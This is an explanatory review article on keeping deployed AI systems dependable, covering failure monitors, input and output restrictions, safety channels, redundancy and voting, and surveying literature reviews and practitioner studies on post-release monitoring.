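# Keeping AI systems dependable after release: failure monitors, input and output restrictions, and redundancy

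## What it means to keep validating an AI system in use

Continuous validation is the practice of checking and safeguarding an AI system while people are using it, to keep it working as intended. Testing before release isn't enough because a system may encounter situations that the tests didn't cover, the world may change after release, and for some systems no practical amount of testing could establish how safe they are. Engineers therefore add monitors that raise an alarm, limits on what the system may take in or do, simpler backups that take over in dangerous situations, and spare components.

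Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 90 papers in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*. They define continued validation as anything that observes a deployed system and helps ensure that it also works in situations absent from its development and training data. This includes monitoring, fault tolerance, and any other safety or quality assurance after release. It covers the whole system, not only the learned model. In a self-driving car, the system includes the cameras and radar, the model that recognises objects, the path-planning software, the brakes, and perhaps a human driver. This car is the running example below.

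### Verification, validation and the held-out test

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, an entry in an online systems engineering handbook, defines verification as comparing a system with its required characteristics, or checking that the engineers built the system right. Validation means checking that they built the right system, one that meets the true needs of the people who depend on it. Suppose a car is required to brake for adults and children on foot, but the requirements omit people in wheelchairs. A car that meets these requirements passes verification, but it should not pass validation, because people in wheelchairs also need it to brake for them.

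In machine learning, validation has a narrower meaning. A developer trains the model on part of the data, then counts how often it gets the rest right. This tests only the model, not the whole system, and uses data that wasn't collected the way the finished system would collect it. The accuracy score can also mislead. Myllyaho and colleagues cite work by Nair and others on self-configuring software, in which a less accurate model did better than more accurate ones on a more suitable measure of success.

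Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, make a similar case about benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Average accuracy on a benchmark measures what a system is capable of, but a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and evidence that fits both. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component seems to have failed. A held-out test of the language model would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

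How continuous validation fits beside these older ideas remains unsettled. Myllyaho and colleagues acknowledge that the concept has no established form and that other researchers treat much the same activity as "online testing" or "monitoring testing", so a literature search for one term can miss work that uses another. The term has since reached the standards bodies, and the summary of ISO/IEC 5338 in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* lists continuous validation among the processes specific to AI. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of training material on an EU website, describes it as a stage of the life cycle, closely tied to retraining models whose performance has declined. This is much narrower than the 2021 usage, which also includes components that act within a fraction of a second.

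Validation is used here in a wide sense that includes monitoring and containing a system in use. Traditional validation examines an end product, but many AI systems keep changing after release or are hard to validate satisfactorily beforehand, so some of the assurance has to come from whatever monitors and contains them in use. A backup brake controller counts as validation in this sense, although one could object that it only limits the damage.

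### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for what can go wrong comes from an older field, dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Since every real system fails now and then, the paper adds a second definition as a criterion, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and the answer will differ between a car and a music recommender.

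Dependability has five attributes in this scheme:

- availability, or readiness for correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo repair and modification.

Some of these conflict, such as availability and safety. A self-driving car that pulls over at every shadow it can't identify may hurt few people, but it will often fail to get its passengers where they need to go.

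A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong service that reaches the user. Suppose a car's recognition model was trained on pictures that included almost no overturned lorries. This gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When the car approaches a lorry lying across the motorway, the fault becomes active and the lorry is missing from the car's internal list of nearby objects, which is an error. If a radar reading corrects the list in time, the error doesn't lead to a failure, and many errors are contained within a system in this way. If nothing corrects the list, the planner doesn't slow the car down, which is a failure.

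The chain repeats at every level. When the recognition model outputs a list without the lorry, the model has already failed, but the car so far only has an error inside it. Machine learning papers are easy to misread on this point because their "error rate" usually means the rate of wrong outputs, which are failures of the model. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a working group with members from the aircraft, rail and car industries, that "error" in machine learning theory can also mean the distance between the function that training found and the ideal one. They also point out that data, rather than instructions as in ordinary software, determine how a learned component behaves. An engineer looking for the lorry fault would therefore find no wrong line of code.

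People can disagree about whether something counts as a failure. The car that ignores the wheelchair complies with its specification, but the specification is faulty. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

### Why testing before release cannot suffice

A test reveals a fault only if one of the test inputs activates it. Trying every possible input is generally impractical even for ordinary software, and for a car on public roads, nobody can list them all. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to specify what the system should do under every set of conditions. The specification for such a system is therefore incomplete, and further testing against it does not fill the gaps.

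One example is an automatic emergency brake that overrides the driver. It can do severe harm by braking wrongly as well as by failing to brake. Traditional safety engineering would rely on a responsible human to step in, but an emergency stop happens too fast for a human to react.

Drift is a change after release in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If a city fills up with electric scooters, the inputs change. If the city reverses the right of way at an unmarked junction, the camera images stay the same but the correct behaviour changes, which the machine-learning literature calls concept drift. The system itself may also change. Pan and colleagues hold that a new model, prompt, tool or workflow requires retesting the affected parts, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid.

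Testing also requires a way to decide whether an output is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. For ordinary software, testers usually check the output against the specification, and they can also compare it with the output of a second program written to the same specification. But the longer a system acts on its own and adapts to its surroundings, the harder it becomes to state in advance what it should do. For example, if a car is driving down a half-blocked street with a cyclist wobbling ahead and a van reversing, several steering angles would be acceptable, and nobody will have specified any of them beforehand.

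After release, a monitor on a running car still has no correct answers to check against, so it has to rely on signs that tend to accompany wrong answers, such as low confidence or disagreement between sensors.

For rare disasters there is a plain statistical obstacle too, and Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), put numbers on it. Suppose that a car has the same small probability F of a fatality in every mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate lies below F, testers need a distance so long that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a death:

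(1 − F)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is approximately −F, so n ≈ −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3.0 / F. Crashes in the United States in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need roughly twelve and a half years to drive that far.

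This is the favourable case, in which nobody dies during the test. With a single death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, for a car about as safe as human drivers, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even longer tests. The formula also assumes that every mile is alike and that the car stays the same throughout, and a software update in the third year would violate the second assumption.

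Driving enough miles to demonstrate safety is feasible for more frequent events, such as injuries. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and for that rate the formula requires just under 4 million failure-free miles. Waymo, which operates driverless cars in several American cities, now reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver would have had over the same distance, a difference of 544 crashes. These are the company's own figures, based on miles its cars drove in the cities where they operate, so the evidence accumulated through use and was not available before the first release.

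### The measures, on one car

Six kinds of measure recur in the literature, and a self-driving car could carry all of them.

- A failure monitor watches the running system and raises an alarm when something seems to malfunction. In the car, it might detect that the camera software has stopped updating its list of objects, and alert the driver.
- An input restriction keeps the system from handling inputs that its makers did not build or test it for. A car tested only on dry roads would not let the driver switch on automatic mode in snow.
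- An output restriction is a hard limit or filter on what the system may do, whatever the model proposes. With another vehicle right alongside, the car does not change into that lane even if the controller suggests it.
- A safety channel is a simpler backup that takes over to keep the situation safe when the main component is compromised. When a sensor detects a vehicle too close in front, the safety channel overrides the main controller and slows the car down.
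- Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same task, so that one can replace another. If the path planner stops working, a second planner of equal ability takes over and the journey continues as before.
- Voting lets several components answer the same question and combines their answers, for example by majority. If two recognition models report a cyclist and a third reports a shadow, the car treats the object as a cyclist.

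Around a language model, software that generates text, engineers usually call an input or output restriction a guardrail.

The measures act at different points in the chain from fault to failure. An input restriction acts first, keeping the triggering situation away from the model so that the fault stays dormant. Voting keeps a failed component's wrong answer from spreading to the rest of the car. An output restriction acts last, when the error is already present and a wrong action is about to follow.

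A failure monitor signals errors and failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it doesn't stop them, so a person or another part of the system must then act. Myllyaho and colleagues describe monitors that only inform a human, which they consider problematic or even dangerous when the situation requires rapid action. Redundancy and safety channels provide the action, but they depend on some form of detection to trigger them. A redundant planner is meant to preserve the full service for the passenger, whereas a safety channel usually reduces it and may not be able to keep the car safe for long. For example, somebody still needs to fetch a car that has stopped in a tunnel.

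Voting needs no separate alarm to override a wrong answer, because the majority outvotes it. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this masking can hide a loss of protection. If one of three voters has broken down and the other two still agree, the car drives on normally and nobody learns that it is less protected, so they say that practical designs generally add error detection.

Spare components and voters help only to the extent that they fail independently. Identical copies suit hardware, assuming that parts wear out at different times. But every copy shares the same design flaws, so protecting against those flaws requires components that different people designed and built separately. For example, three recognition models trained on the same pictures may well all overlook a lorry if those pictures contain no lorries. When several components fail together for the same reason, engineers call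 it a common-cause failure. Such failures limit what redundancy can achieve, however many copies the car carries.

### False alarms, missed failures and coverage

A monitor can make two kinds of error. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, and its missed-failure rate is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through.

Suppose the camera software labels 10,000 objects, 9,900 of them correctly. The monitor flags 495 of the correct labels and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Its false alarm rate is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%, and its missed-failure rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. A more sensitive setting would typically miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms.

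Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself instead of refusing them or referring them to someone else. If the car passes all 575 flagged objects to a remote operator, its coverage is 94.25%. Pan and colleagues would count a justified referral as reliable behaviour, because a system that detects that its reasoning is unsupported does better to hand over than to invent a conclusion. But a car that refers everything is useless even though it makes no mistakes of its own, so a failure rate means little unless coverage is reported with it. Older literature on dependability uses "coverage" differently, to mean how effective a protective technique is.

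Calculating either alarm rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is easy with stored, labelled data. In a live evaluation, which tests the measure on a system in real operation, people have to work out afterwards which outputs were wrong. They must also check a sample of the outputs that raised no alarm, because the missed failures are among them.

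## What literature reviews find: often recommended, seldom described

Published work on these measures is scattered across robotics, car engineering, medicine and software, and each field has its own names for them. Literature reviews bring it together. In a systematic review, the reviewers set search terms and selection rules, apply them to large databases, and record the same facts about every paper that remains. Reviewers of AI research often recommend that developers keep checking a system after release, but they find few papers that explain how to do this or test whether it works.

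### Fourteen papers out of ninety

Myllyaho and colleagues studied how researchers validate practical AI systems. Between November 2019 and March 2020, they searched Scopus, Web of Science, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore. A paper qualified only if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, such as "robot" or "self-driving car"; the word "validation" together with "verification", "testing" or "v-model"; and a term suggesting practical use, such as "customer" or "industry". After they removed duplicates, 1,164 papers remained.

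They cut these down in three stages. From the titles, abstracts and keywords, they kept 372 papers that seemed to present or apply a way of validating a whole AI system. They read the full texts and dropped papers under six pages, workshop papers, and papers that didn't validate anything, which left 142. Finally, they graded the realism of each study on a six-level scale and kept only the top three levels. A robot dodging a single box in an ordinary room would fail this stage, but the same robot on a carefully designed obstacle course could pass. Of the 90 remaining papers, 65 described tests in a realistic but not real setting, 22 described tests by researchers in a real environment, and only three described a system that somebody in industry was actively using.

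Fourteen of the 90 papers reported any measure for continuous validation.

| Measure | Papers | Highest rigour score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety channel | 5 | 2.5 |
| Failure monitor | 4 | 2 |
| Output restriction | 2 | 2.5 |
| Input restriction | 2 | 1.5 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 2 |
| Voting | 1 | 2 |

The entries add up to 15 because one paper, about a self-driving car, covers both a safety channel and an output restriction. The review's conclusion gives slightly different totals, 13 papers and seven classes of method, but its appendix lists 14 papers.

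Twelve of the fourteen papers that report a continuous measure are about robots or cars, although only 31 of all 90 papers are. The other 59 papers cover subjects that include crop sensors, medical software and sales tools. Only two of them report a continuous measure, in both cases an input restriction, and neither is among the seven medical papers. Engineers have long built emergency stops and backup controllers into robots and cars, which may explain part of the difference.

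The danger a system poses does not by itself explain whether its paper describes safeguards. Myllyaho and colleagues judged the worst probable result of a malfunction to be death for 17 systems, and eleven of those 17 papers report no continuous measure. Five of the eleven mainly present a testing tool, so their authors had little reason to describe the safeguards of the system they tried it on. The other six describe systems that could kill someone, without explaining what would protect people after release.

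### How thin the descriptions are

A developer who wanted to copy one of these measures would usually find too little detail to work from. The failure monitor that Myllyaho and colleagues chose as their main example comes from a 2019 paper by Jha and others on autonomous vehicles. It observes the car's other components and alerts the human driver when one shows signs of failing. The paper doesn't discuss exactly what the monitor observes. A developer would need to know which signals it reads, how far a signal may stray before the alarm sounds, and how long the driver then has to react. The paper is about a method for injecting faults into a car's software to see which ones cause trouble, so the monitor is only background.

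The only example of voting is a robot built by Wang and others (2018) that assembles small objects by imitating a person. Several components analyze video of the person and vote on which motion the person is making, and the robot acts on the result. Myllyaho and colleagues could not find a clear account of how the vote works. How much protection a vote gives depends on how ties are broken, whether some components' votes count for more, and whether the components are different enough to make different mistakes.

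The only example of redundancy is a 2018 paper by Yan and others, which describes a car's software controller in which every component responsible for a task has a duplicate. The paper gives so few implementation details that the reviewers based much of their description on an older general paper about fault-tolerant control, which Yan and others cite. This part of the review therefore describes redundancy in control engineering generally and contains little about redundancy in systems that learn.

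One of the two input restrictions arguably isn't a restriction. Jonsson and others (2012) built a tool that assigns incoming fault reports to development teams. It ignores words such as "error" and "ericsson" because they are so common in the company's reports that they make the predictions worse. The tool still handles every report, and dropping common words is an ordinary way of preparing text to improve accuracy.

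Other classifications are debatable too. One of the five safety channels comes from a 2013 paper by Portugal and Rocha about a group of patrolling robots. When one robot fails, the others take over its tasks. That looks more like redundancy, since the patrol carries on. There are so few papers that reclassifying this one would double the examples of redundancy from one to two. The tally is good evidence that this literature rarely reported these measures, but it can't reliably show which measures were more common.

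The best documented example is the car with two measures in a 2018 paper by Li and others, which states clear conditions for slowing down and for staying out of a lane. The car existed only in a traffic simulator, so the paper can't show how often a real sensor would misjudge the distance and make the car brake unnecessarily.

### What the rigour scores measure

Myllyaho and colleagues scored each paper's rigour from 0 to 3. A paper could earn up to one point each for describing its context, describing its study design, and discussing validity, meaning why its results might be wrong or not apply in other settings. They remark that continuous measures often appeared in papers with low scores, and the individual scores support this. Of the fourteen papers, one scores 2.5, six score 2, five score 1.5 and two score 1. Twelve don't discuss validity at all.

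The fourteen papers with continuous measures were about as rigorous as other papers on practical AI systems. Eleven of them (79%) score 1.5 or 2, the same share as among all 90 papers, and one scores 2.5 or more, compared with seven of the 90. Scores are low because papers across the whole field tend to leave out any discussion of validity.

The scores also apply to each study as a whole, not to its description of the measure. The paper by Jha and others has full marks for context and design, but its monitor is left unexplained. The reviewers recorded how each system was validated before release and whether the paper mentioned a continuous measure for use afterwards, but not whether anyone had tested that measure. The only one of the fourteen systems in active industrial use was a fleet of search-and-rescue robots with a failure monitor, in a 2017 paper by Balta and others. Someone thought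 the robots worth deploying, but a reader would need the monitor's false alarm rate and missed-failure rate to know whether it helped.

### Why so few papers reported anything

Myllyaho and colleagues do not assume that a system had no continuous measure just because its paper doesn't describe one. Many of the papers cover a system only up to its initial validation, and most of the settings are academic. A research group that builds a crop sensor, tests it for a season and publishes the result may never operate it for long enough to need a monitor. Thirteen of the 76 papers without a continuous measure mainly describe a way of testing systems, which left little room to discuss what happened to the system afterwards. Excluding those thirteen raises the share of papers with a continuous measure only from 16% to 18%, so they explain little of why the share is low.

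The reviewers also admit weaknesses in their procedure. The first author did most of the selection and analysis alone and consulted the others only on unclear cases. A second reader might have doubted some of the cases the first author found clear, and might well have questioned the words "error" and "ericsson". The reviewers warn that their categories came only from the selected papers and may be incomplete.

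The search terms are a more serious limitation. They included "validation", "verification" and "testing", but not "monitoring", "fault tolerance", "redundancy", "drift" or "backup". A paper about a monitor for a running robot would not appear among the 1,164 if it never used the word "validation". The reviewers' choice was sensible, because looser terms brought in many irrelevant papers about held-out tests. But it means that they counted how often papers about validation also mention a measure for use after release, not all research on those measures. The count is a fair test of whether researchers who validate AI systems think beyond the release date, and it shows that few wrote about it.

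### Does the gap persist?

Five years later, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on monitoring specifically. The team searched the same four databases, plus a preprint server and the first 200 results of a Google search, because much of the knowledge about running AI systems is in grey literature, meaning material that has not appeared in academic journals or conference proceedings. The searches returned 7,186 items, of which 60 passed screening. Following the references of those 60, and the later works that cite them, added 34 more. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are grey: 39 product websites, 16 preprints, a technical report and a blog.

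Sixteen of the 94 report on monitoring practices and challenges, for example through interviews. The other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and Naveed and colleagues recorded the kind of evaluation each had.

| Evaluation | Academic sources | Grey sources | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only claims about use | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

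More than half of the sources have no formal evaluation, and these are mostly product websites. Companies tend to report how widely customers use a tool instead. One supplier claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and another says it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. Even if these numbers are true, they don't show how many wrong outputs the tools missed. Of the 24 academic sources, only three lack an evaluation, and a third of them include a live one.

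Even the live evaluations differ in how directly they test the monitor. Naveed and colleagues point out that a detection rate evaluates the monitor directly, whereas an improvement in the model's accuracy or in sales after the monitor triggers a response is only indirect evidence. Across all the evaluations, the most frequently reported measure of operational performance is latency, the delay that the monitor adds. Customers need this information, but it doesn't show whether the monitor detects the failures that matter.

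The shortage is greatest for generative AI, which produces text or images. Fifty of the 94 sources cover it, and 46 of those are grey literature. Many of the tools use one language model to judge the output of another. According to Naveed and colleagues, there is only weak evidence that these judgements match those of users and experts, or remain reliable when the monitored model or the conditions of use change.

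### Alarms without remedies

Descriptions of how to detect problems have clearly improved since 2021. Naveed and colleagues sort the techniques into six stages: defining what to watch, observing the system, detecting problems, notifying people, analysing the cause, and responding. They list nine techniques for detection alone, including statistical comparisons between current and earlier data, fixed rules, and trained classifiers. A developer reading this literature would at least learn which signals a monitor can use.

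They list two responses. One is automatic enforcement of guardrails, which blocks or alters an unacceptable output. The other is automatic retraining, which updates the model, for example with newer data. Both carry out a planned action in a situation somebody foresaw. If the alarm has another cause, such as a broken data feed, people have to find it. Finding the cause among interacting components is the most frequently reported difficulty in the collection. Of the 31 sources that mention it, only a few offer direct help.

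The 2026 classification has no category for safety channels, the most common measure in the 2021 tally, or for redundancy and voting. This is partly because Naveed and colleagues searched for monitoring, observability and detection, but not for backups or voting. They do recommend switching to a fallback model as one possible response, but only as a direction for future work.

Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps of an AI agent, the computing infrastructure, and the application in which people use the results. No source covers all five, and eight cover four. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps using software tools. A model that forecasts electricity demand, for example, has no agent layer, so four layers would be complete coverage. Still, most sources cover far fewer, monitoring either the model alone or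 the model and data preparation. If a wrong forecast comes from a faulty server or from the way an application displays the result, a monitor on the model may show nothing unusual.

Coverage is uneven even among types of drift. Many sources monitor changes in the inputs, but only two monitor concept drift, such as when the city reverses its right-of-way rule. Concept drift is hard to confirm without the correct answers, which often arrive late or never once the system is in use.

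### Reviews of guidance, medicine and perception

The literature collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contains similar complaints about guidance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines workshops with a review of 87 papers. The review started from 23 papers that either contained real examples of monitoring or advanced its methods, then followed citations and suggestions from workshop participants. The absence of standards and the need for practical instructions came up repeatedly. Some authors find it unclear what to measure, and Morales and others warn that the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading performance figures.

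Rao and colleagues sorted the papers by the purpose of the monitoring, such as checking whether the system still works as intended, resists attacks, or complies with the law. Fewer papers dealt with infrastructure and legal compliance than with other purposes. Naveed and colleagues sorted by type of evaluation instead, so the 87 papers can't be added to the 78 sources. The collection also grew through citations and recommendations, so it can't be used to estimate how common any kind of monitoring is. It does show that authors who approach the subject from different directions lack the same things.

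One of the works they cite, by Kemell and others, offers the more hopeful explanation that useful research may already exist under a different description. This is plausible because the results of the reviews above depend so much on search terms. A method for supervising a chemical plant may suit an AI system well, but a search for AI monitoring would probably not find it.

A 2024 review by Andersen and others examined methods for monitoring the performance of clinical AI and the reasons for choosing among them. Naveed and colleagues report that it also highlighted a lack of empirical evidence and practical guidance. This is consistent with the 2021 review by Myllyaho and colleagues, in which none of the seven medical papers included continuous measures. The shortage in medicine is therefore unlikely to be due only to how Myllyaho and colleagues searched.

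The literature on machine perception, the part of a robot or car that interprets sensor data, seems to be richer. A 2025 survey by Ferreira and others covers threats to such systems, ways to work out what a safety monitor must do, monitoring strategies, techniques for recovering from failure, and methods for evaluating monitors. Another survey, by Rahman and others, groups monitors for robot perception by the evidence they use: past experience in similar situations, inconsistencies while the system runs, or the model's own uncertainty. The attention to recovery and evaluation suggests that the weak coverage of response in the 2026 review does not extend to every field. The review's search for work on monitoring in production mostly missed this research.

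Naveed and colleagues discuss fourteen earlier reviews related to monitoring machine learning, but they found only nine published evaluations of a monitor on a running system.

### Why the counts do not form a trend

The percentages from the 2021 and 2026 reviews don't show a trend, because the reviews counted different things. In 2021, Myllyaho and colleagues found that 14 of 90 papers (16%) reported continuous validation, counting any paper that mentioned it, even in one sentence. In 2026, Naveed and colleagues found that 9 of 78 sources (12%) had a live evaluation. That is a stricter test, because a monitor had to be tested in live use, and their review included only sources about monitoring, 94 in all.

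The reviews' inclusion rules affect their figures in opposite ways. A research paper about a fruit-sorting robot that has a simple backup controller and was tested thoroughly on a realistic production line could enter the 2021 review, and would count towards the fourteen if it mentioned the backup. The 2026 rules would exclude the paper unless it focused on monitoring and practitioners had developed or used the approach. The website of a company that sells drift-detection software could be one of the 45 sources without an evaluation in the 2026 review, but the 2021 search would have missed it because it covered only scientific databases.

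A third case, a laboratory comparison of ten monitors on stored images, would probably fall outside both reviews. Myllyaho and colleagues wanted whole systems in realistic settings, and Naveed and colleagues explicitly rejected approaches supported only by a benchmark or a simulation. Neither count therefore reflects how much experimental research exists on these measures. The 2026 review's rule also makes live evaluations look more common than they are among all papers on monitoring, because it removes many papers that never left the laboratory. The product websites make them look rarer.

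The two collections hardly overlap in subject either. Twelve of the fourteen papers in the 2021 collection were about robots and cars, which run their models on board. Only one source in the 2026 collection deals with models that run on such devices. Nearly all the others concern models on central servers, where a firm can store every input and output and examine them later. A monitor in a car has limited computing power and perhaps a fraction of a second to respond. The better descriptions in 2026 are therefore an improvement for software services, and they don't show that a paper would describe the 2019 car monitor more fully today.

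Careful procedure can't remove all of this uncertainty. Two of the 2026 reviewers independently screened every source, an improvement on the 2021 review, which had a single main analyst. They then split up the sources, so only one person extracted the details from most of them, and they did not calculate how often their screening decisions agreed. They also left out grey sources, including some suppliers' material, whose terms of use forbid research or comparison with competitors without permission.

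None of these figures is a rate of use in industry, as Myllyaho and colleagues say of their own. The reviews count publications, so they miss a carmaker that has fitted a backup controller to every vehicle but never published a paper about it, and they count a monitoring product with thousands of customers only once. Firms may also have good reasons not to publish. Records of live operation can contain personal data, and Pratt and Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues cite, note that the law may prevent a company from sharing such records without consent. To find out how common the measures are, and why engineers adopt or avoid them, researchers have to ask the people who run the systems.

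## What practitioners report and what rules require

Practitioners use some of the measures that rarely appear in print. For *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues asked five experienced software architects which safeguards they had used in industry and which they doubted. The interviewers belonged to the team that wrote the 2021 literature review.

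All five architects worked for Finnish companies with international operations. They had five to 20 years of industrial experience with machine learning, in fields such as banking, media and telecommunications. The interviews took place remotely in October 2020 and lasted about two hours each. The interviewers began with open questions, then showed slides of measures taken from research papers and ordinary software engineering. For each measure, they asked whether it made sense, whether the architect had used it, and whether it could be used. The order matters because mentioning a measure unprompted is better evidence of real use than approving of it on a slide.

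### What goes wrong in use

The architects described three kinds of misbehaviour. A model may give a wrong output for some inputs. The incoming data may be broken, for example with several empty fields. Or, because "prediction models predict the past", as one architect put it, the model may decay as the world becomes less like its training data.

Some failures started outside the model. On one platform, the model worked correctly, but a programming error gave each user the predictions meant for the previous user. The architects said such problems can go unnoticed until long after release, when the only symptom is that revenue doesn't rise.

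The practitioners also agreed that the need for protection depends on how much harm an error could cause. An error in a medical device can kill a patient, but a bad video recommendation mostly embarrasses the company. One architect's system could register a user as both a man and a woman because they liked sports and fashion, and this had caused no significant problems.

### Which measures the architects used and which they doubted

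Hard limits on outputs had more support than hard limits on inputs. Executives might refuse to approve an automatic pricing model with no upper or lower limit, and a booking system should never put two passengers in the same seat. But the architects warned against adding many limits, which may rest on wrong assumptions and may allow only the results that somebody already expected.

Practitioners saw a use for filtering out broken input data and capping extreme values. For example, a bank that doesn't know how its model treats exceptionally high incomes might replace such a figure with a lower one that is known to work. It is unclear how common such checks were. Myllyaho and colleagues report in their results that practitioners rarely used input checkers, but their conclusion lists input checking among the most used designs. Only one architect had used a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and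 found it extremely useful, mainly for finding new training examples and gaps in the old ones.

The interviewers also proposed using a second model to check the first one's outputs. The architects were interested but said the second model would need to be trained on outputs known to be wrong, and developers may have to break the main model on purpose to get enough of them.

All five architects brought up tracking the statistics of inputs over time, a measure missing from the slides. Many also mentioned tracking outputs. If a system that used to approve half of all loan applications suddenly approves all of them, something has probably gone wrong. Such monitoring can reveal drift, but it won't stop an individual bad decision. It also needs access to the data, which developers may not have when the model runs on a customer's device.

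The practitioners were less convinced by watching the model's internals. Most thought processor use and similar signals were useful only during development. Only one had knowingly monitored the activity of individual nodes in a neural network, and found it laborious. Another pointed out that an unusual activation shows that a situation is exceptional, but not why.

The architects' opinions on spare models depended on how the system would use them. They rejected identical copies of a model as protection against its mistakes, since copies help only when a machine running one of them fails. They thought recovery blocks, which pass an input to a different model when the first one's answer looks faulty, were somewhat useful as a fallback, though these require a way to recognise a faulty answer. They preferred to decide in advance which model handles which kind of input. Two favoured a "multi-armed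 bandit", in which several models share the traffic and the more successful ones gradually receive more of it. This works when success is quick to measure, as with clicks on a recommendation, and a few poor answers do little harm, so it doesn't suit a medical device, which has to give its best answer immediately.

Four of the five had seen voting in use and were mostly satisfied with it, whereas the 2021 literature review found it in only one paper out of 90. However, the voting they had seen usually happened inside a single packaged model, with no way to inspect the individual votes or notice a broken voter. Data scientists often combine models this way to raise accuracy, so the popularity of voting doesn't show that companies use it as a safeguard.

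One architect had used a default output on a media site, where the front page shows the most popular items when the recommender produces nothing acceptable. Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that nearly every system should have some fallback of this kind as a last resort.

The architects also explained why projects leave safeguards out. Spare models take money and time, and many companies struggle to maintain even one model. Data scientists often come from universities and may not know commercial software engineering routines, while software engineers may avoid working on the model. Customers seldom ask for safeguards because they don't know enough about the field to want them. Some are intimidated when a developer raises fault tolerance early in a project. These reasons suggest that many systems do lack safeguards.

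### Larger studies of monitoring

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 interview and survey studies. Forty-three of them report a total of 4,758 participants, from 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses. The other seven give no number, and some people may have taken part in more than one study.

In 15 of the 50 studies, practitioners reported that teams consider monitoring and future changes important but mostly think about them only after launch. In five, they said teams often don't test or monitor models in production at all. Practitioners found it hard to choose a measure of success because results in live use depend on users and surroundings as well as the model. It can also take a long time to collect enough observations to draw a conclusion.

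Nahar and colleagues counted the studies that mention a problem, not the people who have it, so the total of 4,758 doesn't mean that thousands of people complained about monitoring. Many of the studies were about other subjects, such as fairness or teamwork, so the researchers warn against assuming a problem was absent because a study didn't mention it.

A survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and others found that most models in production had no monitoring, and that teams who did monitor tended to watch the inputs and outputs. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and add their own survey of 91 respondents in 11 countries. Of these, 70% had encountered problems with systems in operation, such as falling accuracy, slow responses and security violations. The other 30% had not, either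 because their systems worked well or because nobody monitored them closely enough.

Most of the 91 respondents preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked systems by hand because the tools were too complicated or didn't suit their problem. Respondents found it difficult to set alarm thresholds and reported alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alarms that they stop paying attention to them. A monitor that misses few failures may therefore still not protect anyone if its false alarms lead staff to ignore it. Respondents wanted future tools to recommend how to resolve problems, the area where the 2026 literature review found techniques least developed.

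Some organisations collect a lot of monitoring data. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations. Their teams recorded signals from data processing, the model and the surrounding application, as well as information about customers and business results. There is also no shortage of commercial products. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists generative AI monitoring from established software suppliers such as Splunk, New Relic and Sentry. The harder part seems to be fitting a tool to a particular system and acting on the results.

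### For agents, people do much of the checking

Companies that run AI agents rely heavily on human supervision. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or being piloted. Of these systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate the results. A cap on steps is a simple output restriction, since it limits how far a mistake can go before someone can see it.

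Companies also reduce risk by choosing who uses their agents. Just over half of the systems serve the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said that they release an agent internally first because errors there do less damage and supervision is easier. Even when agents serve outside customers, they typically assist an expert who makes the final check. There is time for this check because two thirds of the surveyed systems are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. Agents that hold spoken conversations and systems that drive cars must respond too quickly for a person to review each output first.

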